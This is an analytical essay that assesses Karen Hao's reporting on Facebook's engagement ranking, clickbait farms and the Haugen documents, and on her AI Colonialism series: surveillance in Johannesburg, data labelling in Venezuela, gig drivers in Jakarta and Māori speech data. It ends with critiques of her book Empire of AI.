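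Osborne called the analysis flawed because many of the pages had never earned money on Facebook. Hao agreed that her figure covered pages associated with clickbait operators, not pages that Facebook had paid. But Osborne's correction partly strengthened her case. She had found that 35% of the Cambodian pages had registered directly for payments, and he put the share at about half, though he added that only 30 of them were still earning. Google confirmed that the YouTube channels Hao had identified broke its rules, and closed them all.

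Her account of Myanmar is less well supported. In 2015, legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement there. Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide in 2016, and by 2018 legitimate media ran none of the top ten. The payments probably contributed to this change, but many people in Myanmar were coming online at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. Allen released his code so that others could test the method. However, Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, ended Instant Articles in 2023 and closed CrowdTangle in 2024, which makes the work hard to repeat.

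### Did leadership put growth above fixes?

By then there was much more evidence about what Facebook's leaders had known. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and given them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified in the Senate, Hao published an explanation of the ranking models Haugen described and noted that the testimony closely matched her own March article.

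The documents are selective. Kissane explains in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that the SEC disclosures consist of eight letters, each accusing the company of misleading investors in a particular way and backed by many internal posts and memos. Most of the memos were still unpublished when she wrote. Gizmodo published some of them after a committee of outside academics and a civil liberties technologist had reviewed them. The letters are weaker evidence than the memos because Haugen's lawyers were making a case.

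Some of the memos are hard to dismiss. In 2018 Facebook had reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a points total for comments, shares and reactions. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that staff later proposed to stop boosting posts for being likely to set off long chains of sharing, because the boost favoured false and divisive material. Facebook made the change for posts about politics and health. An internal note from April 2020 recorded Zuckerberg's view on extending it: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions measure. This written record of his view is close to the rule that Hao's sources had described to her.

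The angry-face reaction is a more mixed case because Facebook did eventually fix the problem. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from the documents that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as worth five likes from 2017. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before, which makes the long delay look worse.

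Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied to the Wall Street Journal's series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, writing that it was "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than the problem, and that rejecting one did not mean nobody was working on others. This is reasonable in general, but he did not discuss the April 2020 note, which describes the tradeoff Zuckerberg would not accept. Facebook's decision to show fewer viral videos is better evidence for the company. Zuckerberg said in January 2018 that the change had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. Leaders did sometimes give up engagement, so Hao's statement that everything Facebook did came from a single desire for growth is too strong. But the documents support her narrower finding that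 fixes often had to pass an engagement test, and that some failed it.

### Does engagement ranking make people more polarised?

The documents give much weaker support to Hao's other claim. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes a late 2018 analysis of 14 publishers, which found that people were more likely to click on a link when the post had drawn more negative comments. That finding is about clicks, but to learn whether a ranked feed changes people's politics, researchers have to give similar people different feeds.

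Academics working with Meta tested the effects of feed ranking during the 2020 US election and published the first results in 2023. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first and everyone else kept the normal ranked feed. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their views on political issues and their feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

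A companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues' *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced how much 23,000 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

Bagchi and colleagues challenged the first experiment in a 2024 letter to *Science* because Meta had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation in the middle of the study. The researchers calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force. Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote the letter, had already criticised Facebook's ranking in the Conversation article *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*, which repeated Hao's troll-farm figures.

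The experiment still stands, because users were assigned feeds at random, but the letter changes what the result means. Guess and colleagues compared a newest-first feed with a ranked feed that was policed more strictly than usual, so they may have missed harm done by the ordinary ranked feed. Experiments of this kind also can't detect how ranking changes what gets posted. Publishers and clickbait farms write for the ranking models, and changing the feeds of a few thousand users doesn't change what they write. If ranking polarises people mainly by making everyone's posts angrier, both groups in the experiment see the angrier posts.

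Researchers ran more recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, where they could work without the company's help. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues had about 800 users rate posts from an engagement-ranked feed and a newest-first feed. Of the political posts, 46% in the engagement-ranked feed expressed hostility to the other side, against 38% in the newest-first feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues tested how such posts affect people. Their browser extension used a language model to spot hostile political posts and moved them down or up the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days in 2024. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing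 more made them about 2 points colder.

Together, these two experiments suggest how engagement ranking could polarise people, because it selects somewhat more hostile posts and hostile posts have a small effect on feelings. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of ranking on polarisation directly by assigning nearly 5,000 US users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed showed no significant change in their dislike of the other party, but they moved towards conservative positions on several issues. They also began following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards.

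The public experiments don't show that what Hao's anonymous researcher said about engagement-maximising models holds in general. They show that what a feed promotes can change political attitudes, but not how years of using Facebook's ordinary feed affected people before 2020. Facebook's internal studies might help answer that question, but the company has not published them.

### The team and the fact-checkers

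Meta moved the Responsible AI team into its Social Impact group in 2022. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had split up the team, sending most members to work on generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue investing in responsible AI.

At the March 2021 hearing, Zuckerberg told Congress that independent fact-checking was one of his main defences against misinformation. On 7 January 2025 he announced the end of the programme in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and it closed that April. Joel Kaplan, who had just succeeded Clegg, set out the new policy. His policy team had earlier asked for misinformation models to affect both parties equally. Meta also stopped limiting political posts in people's feeds, a practice it had begun in 2021. It replaced fact-checking with Community Notes,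 which is still in use in 2026. Users write the corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

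## What did the AI Colonialism series report, and does its thesis hold?

Hao's reporting on Facebook began with the company's staff in California and by late 2021 also covered clickbait operators who targeted Myanmar. Her last project for MIT Technology Review, the AI Colonialism series, was entirely about people outside Silicon Valley. The magazine published it between 19 and 22 April 2022, a few weeks after she left.

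AI colonialism is the thesis that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns by extracting data and cheap labour from poorer communities for the gain of richer ones. In her introduction to the series, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, Hao drew two parallels with colonialism. She wrote that companies keep expanding to collect more data, and that they look for cheap, insecure labour, often in the Global South. She cautioned that it would diminish past traumas to say the industry was repeating colonial violence, and that companies neither seize land as the conquistadors did nor depend on mass slavery. But she also made a stronger claim, that AI is "impoverishing the communities and countries" that have no say in its development, and that former empires had already impoverished the same places.

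The MIT Knight Science Journalism Fellowship Program and the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, supported the series. Hao's reporting partners were Heidi Swart in South Africa, Andrea Paola Hernández in Venezuela and Nadine Freischlad in Indonesia, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Technologies Fueling Modern Colonialism?* (2022).

Hao took much of the idea from *The Costs of Connection* (2019), a book by the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who call their thesis data colonialism. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) restates the thesis that turning people's lives into data for profit is a new seizure of resources, on a par with the land grab that began historical colonialism. Couldry and Mejias mean this literally, as a new stage of colonialism, and they think it can happen anywhere, including in rich countries.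 Hao's version concentrates on formerly colonised places and gives labour as much attention as data.

She also hoped to suggest what "decolonial AI" might look like. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac had urged AI researchers to use the history of colonialism to foresee harm, and to learn from the people who usually suffer it.

### South Africa: cameras for those who pay

Vumacam, a private company, had more than 6,600 cameras by early 2022, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. In the Pulitzer Center's *South Africa’s Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022), Hao and Swart explained how the network operates. Cameras on roadside poles send video over fibre-optic lines to a software platform. One program reads number plates and looks for wanted vehicles. Another uses 100 hours of footage to learn what is normal in front of each camera, and flags anything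 else. Private security firms rent the feeds, which cost 730 rand (about $50) per camera a month in 2019. The firms' staff respond to an alert by dismissing it, sending a guard or calling the police. In the control room the reporters visited, the software had flagged a man for running and a woman for standing in a hall while texting. The operator dismissed both alerts.

Vumacam first put cameras where it could find customers, so rich suburbs had many and Soweto, which is poor and mostly Black, had none. Hao and Swart concluded that the people paying for the surveillance are mostly white and those with no say in it are mostly Black. Michael Kwet, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, compared the cameras to the passbooks that Black people had to carry under apartheid. The comparison is accurate about who makes the decisions. But the cameras also film the suburbs' own residents, and the article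 has no figures on whether guards stop Black people more often, which would be the best test of the comparison.

Vumacam's spokesperson, Cathryn Pearman, said the technology "does not have mass surveillance capability nor intention" and dismissed the activists' concerns as propaganda. Her statement that Vumacam did not use facial recognition is credible, because a facial recognition supplier that had held talks with the company said the cameras were unsuitable for it. Her broader denial is hard to accept, because Vumacam's product software manager told the reporters that the company wanted enough coverage to leave vehicles no way to "hide from the system". Customers could also add any number plate to a private watchlist without vetting.

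The Johannesburg Roads Agency, which approves structures on pavements, had refused Vumacam further permits until the city regulated surveillance cameras. The article dates this dispute to 2021, but McLeod (2020), in *Vumacam wins ‘spy camera’ court case against city*, reported the company's court victory in August 2020. The judge held that the agency's job was to protect roads, not human rights, and did not rule on privacy.

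Johannesburg adopted a by-law in February 2025 that would have required owners to register every camera overlooking a public space, pay fees and renew their approval each year, according to BusinessTech's *Important information for people who have security cameras in Joburg* (2025). Vumacam called the restrictions "onerous and overly restrictive" in a statement quoted in The Citizen's *City of Joburg to repeal private CCTV by-law*. Three organisations, including OUTA and AfriForum, went to court, and the city repealed the by-law that September, according to OUTA's *Repeal of City of Johannesburg CCTV bylaw and public participation concerns*. AfriForum was pleased that the networks would stay with "the communities that built and funded them". Hao and Swart had objected to this arrangement because people who could not afford to contribute had no say in it.

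Thami Nkosi, a Soweto activist, told the reporters he feared the state would come to rely on private cameras because it could not run such a network itself. The government of Gauteng, Johannesburg's province, now relies on them heavily. It had access to 7,271 Vumacam cameras in 2025/26, compared with 960 of its own, according to ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026). Moyo (2026), in *Gauteng’s R124m CCTV network stirs political storm*, described a dispute over whether the province's own cameras work. Nkosi also expected governments to use such access against activists, but the case ITWeb covered, the killing of nine women, is the kind of crime Vumacam says its cameras are for.

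### Venezuela: eleven cents in two hours

Self-driving cars need models trained on video in which people have labelled every vehicle, pedestrian and tree. In 2017 carmakers began paying heavily for this labelling, just as Venezuela's economy was collapsing. Hao and Hernández reported the consequences in *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022). By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labelling platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75% of their workforces. From 2019 the American company Scale AI used referral codes and a social media campaign to recruit workers in Venezuela for its own platform, Remotasks.

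In early 2020 Scale invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, which promised training, minimum hourly pay and bonuses. Workers soon found that the platform undercounted their hours. Scale then stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week, cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment. Many said they never received their last payment. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, replied that company records showed no outstanding payments. But one worker showed the reporters an eight-month dispute that customer service had marked as resolved without paying her.

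Hernández also tried Remotasks herself. She earned $0.11 in two hours, which included a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each:

$0.11 ÷ 2 hours = $0.055 an hour

Park said that workers in Venezuela averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour, over 16 times as much. Both figures could be right. A practised worker who finished the same tasks in about seven minutes would have earned the 11 cents at Scale's average rate. Newcomers spend much of their time on the tutorial and instructions, and make more mistakes. People who give up after an afternoon also have little effect on an average across all the hours worked. The trial therefore fairly represents a recruit's first two hours, but not typical pay.

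Park did not say whether the hours behind Scale's average included training, waiting or rejected work. Hernández's 20 tasks should have paid 20 cents, and the article does not explain why they paid nine cents less. Even at Scale's average, a 60-hour week would have paid only about $54.

The article focuses on Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who worked for Appen, an older labelling company. She had trained as an oil and gas engineer in Venezuela and moved to Colombia in 2019, where she fell ill with diabetes. At first she averaged $70 a week working from home, but then tasks became scarce. Some weeks she made $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal, though occasionally she made $300 in a few hours. She kept an alarm on at night so she wouldn't miss a task. Appen once suspended her for "dishonest answers" and took months to restore her account, even though its customer service had confirmed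 the suspension was a mistake. Christina Golden, a spokesperson, said Appen paid above minimum wage and was working to improve its processes.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. Labelling has also spread across Africa. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces 17 firms working across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The workers in that study objected to their conditions, not to the work itself. Fuentes had said much the same in 2022, when she hoped Appen would become a more traditional employer.

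### Indonesia: drivers against the dispatch algorithm

Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing company, uses algorithms to give jobs to its drivers and to penalise those who stop working, even because of illness. In the Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022), Hao and Freischlad described how drivers in Jakarta resist together. They meet at roadside stalls, which they call base camps, and share what they have learned about the app. A driver named Kejo was getting too many food deliveries, so he rejected them and accepted only passengers until the algorithm adjusted, which left him without work for a week. Other drivers use unauthorised apps to fake their location and appear to be working while they rest.

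The drivers also won changes openly. Gojek began charging customers for parking at some malls and offices after drivers complained about paying for it themselves. In 2018 a drivers' association threatened to strike during the Asian Games, and the transport ministry then gave motorbike taxis legal recognition.

Kejo's daily earnings had fallen from at least 700,000 rupiah in 2016 to 300,000 ($21) at most. At 300,000 a day, he would still pass Jakarta's monthly minimum wage of 4.6 million rupiah in 16 days, before fuel and repairs. He considered himself one of the lucky ones. Tanah Sullivan of GoTo, Gojek's parent company, said that most drivers worked part-time, that their satisfaction was improving and that the company offered health insurance and sick pay.

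Later research suggests that the solidarity was less widespread. *A typology of labour agency in the gig economy* (2025) draws on a survey of 997 Jakarta drivers and 30 interviews about the pandemic. Some drivers resisted together, but fear of the platforms, competition for jobs and the movement's lack of leaders held others back. In *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia's female gig workers* (2026), Suci Lestari Yuana, a researcher whom Hao and Freischlad had quoted, reported on women drivers. She wrote that drivers still counted as partners, with no minimum wage or sick pay. One mother told Yuana that she risked losing bonuses whenever she logged off to collect her children.

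### New Zealand: a language model of their own

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, wanted software to transcribe interviews with elderly speakers of te reo, the Māori language. To train a speech recognition model, it needed recordings with transcripts, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the station instead wrote sentences and asked people to record themselves reading them aloud, so every recording came with its transcript. A competition with a $5,000 prize brought in 310 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation and reached 86% accuracy.

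The station kept its archive off Facebook and YouTube and built its own platform. It also drew up a licence that limits access to the data to organisations that respect Māori values, keep to what contributors agreed to and pass the benefits back. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team a year earlier, told Hao she would like to see more licences of this kind. But by 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and nobody knew whether Te Hiku could enforce it. The station controlled its data but still depended on others for much of the technology, and it expected to need the big technology companies to get te reo onto ordinary phones.

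### How far the analogy goes

Colonial history probably helps determine who does this work. Hao told Adams (2022), in *Will the future of AI repeat past injustices?*, that AI colonialism was both a legacy and something new, because history had predisposed some populations to certain jobs in the industry. Some work does follow old imperial ties. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) gives the example of Indians labelling images for British companies. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds French-speaking African countries working for French AI producers, but also many links that do not fit this pattern.

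Venezuela is one of the places that fit the series' thesis badly. It was a Spanish colony, but its labellers worked on American platforms, partly for German carmakers. Florian Alexander Schmidt, who studies the industry, told Hao and Hernández that the platforms had found a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure there, and that the next crisis could create the same mixture elsewhere. That mixture explains the platforms' choice of Venezuela better than colonial history does.

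Fuentes's experience also complicates Hao's claim that AI impoverishes such communities. "I've survived because of this platform," she said. Appen paid her about as much as a Colombian call centre and let her manage her illness at home. Falling oil prices and hyperinflation had ruined her prospects before she depended on Appen. Hao and Hernández acknowledged that labelling was a lifeline for people without other options. But those people had little power to object when platforms cut their pay or closed their accounts. The evidence from Venezuela supports the charge of exploitation, which can happen even when a job beats the alternatives, but it does not show that AI made the country poorer.

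Crime raises a similar difficulty in South Africa, where the murder rate was more than four times that of the United States. People there have an obvious reason to buy protection that has nothing to do with colonial ambition. Hao and Swart answered that inequality drives crime and that apartheid left the country deeply unequal. That is a fair account of the background, but it doesn't help residents decide what to do about robbery now. It is also unclear how much the cameras help. Vumacam credited them with 85 arrests in one commercial district in seven months, but did not know how many had led to convictions.

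Gojek is an Indonesian company with an Indonesian founder, so there seems to be no coloniser. Yuana replies that AI colonialism is about more than foreign ownership, because platforms keep control while workers carry the risks. But if ownership doesn't matter, the term covers almost any harsh employer that uses an algorithm. Gojek's international investors are a better link to Hao's thesis, although the article does not show how much of drivers' lost income went abroad.

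Scholars had raised related objections before the series. Segura and Waisbord argued that data collection lacks the brutal physical violence of colonialism, and preferred the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias replied that colonial rule had always used varied methods, including law and science, and that its core was a few people's claim to the world's resources. Their reply works if colonialism means appropriation, but for readers who think colonialism requires conquest, Hao conceded the main point in her caveat.

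Antonio Casilli, who studies digital labour, warned against treating every unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial, and against portraying former colonies as passive victims. The series avoids portraying them as passive, since the Jakarta drivers and Te Hiku both act for themselves. It is more open to the criticism that it applies the colonial label too broadly, because it groups a South African security company, an American labelling platform and an Indonesian taxi app under one heading.

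### *Empire of AI*

Hao extended the argument to OpenAI in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argued that the company uses promises of abundance to justify rapid growth, and that this growth takes labour and natural resources from most of the world to enrich a few people and companies in the United States. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, Deck (2025) found the case "compellingly argued" and strongest where Hao reported from particular places. In Kenya, for example, she met a worker who had filtered violent and toxic content for a couple of dollars an hour, and in Chile and Uruguay she met activists opposing data centres that threatened to take drinking water from communities in drought. But Deck thought the book often left the colonial argument aside to follow intrigue in OpenAI's offices.

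In *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), the historian Quinn Slobodian called the book "tremendously insightful" but rejected its framing. He argued that talk of empire stirs outrage but adds little analysis, and that it often relies on a crude picture of empires as pure plunder. Real empires ruled through local middlemen and traded as well as plundered. This weakens the objection about Gojek, since a local company can serve foreign interests, but it also makes the division between colonisers and colonised less clear. Slobodian added that many users in rich countries profit from technology companies through their pensions. This is a good argument against treating all users as colonised, but it hardly applies to Fuentes.

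They also differ on the remedy. Hao likes to end speeches with the line "when people rise, empires fall". Slobodian calls it misleading, because empires fall for many reasons and nation-states usually replace them. He wants governments in the Global South to build the capacity to control technology within their borders, while Hao puts more weight on communities. In August 2026 she told Mahale, in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*, that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local". She has also argued, in a keynote reported in MIT's *What’s the right path for AI?*, that the benefits of AI don't require the industry's present scale. Te Hiku's 310 hours of speech support that argument for transcribing one language, but they don't show what other uses of AI require.
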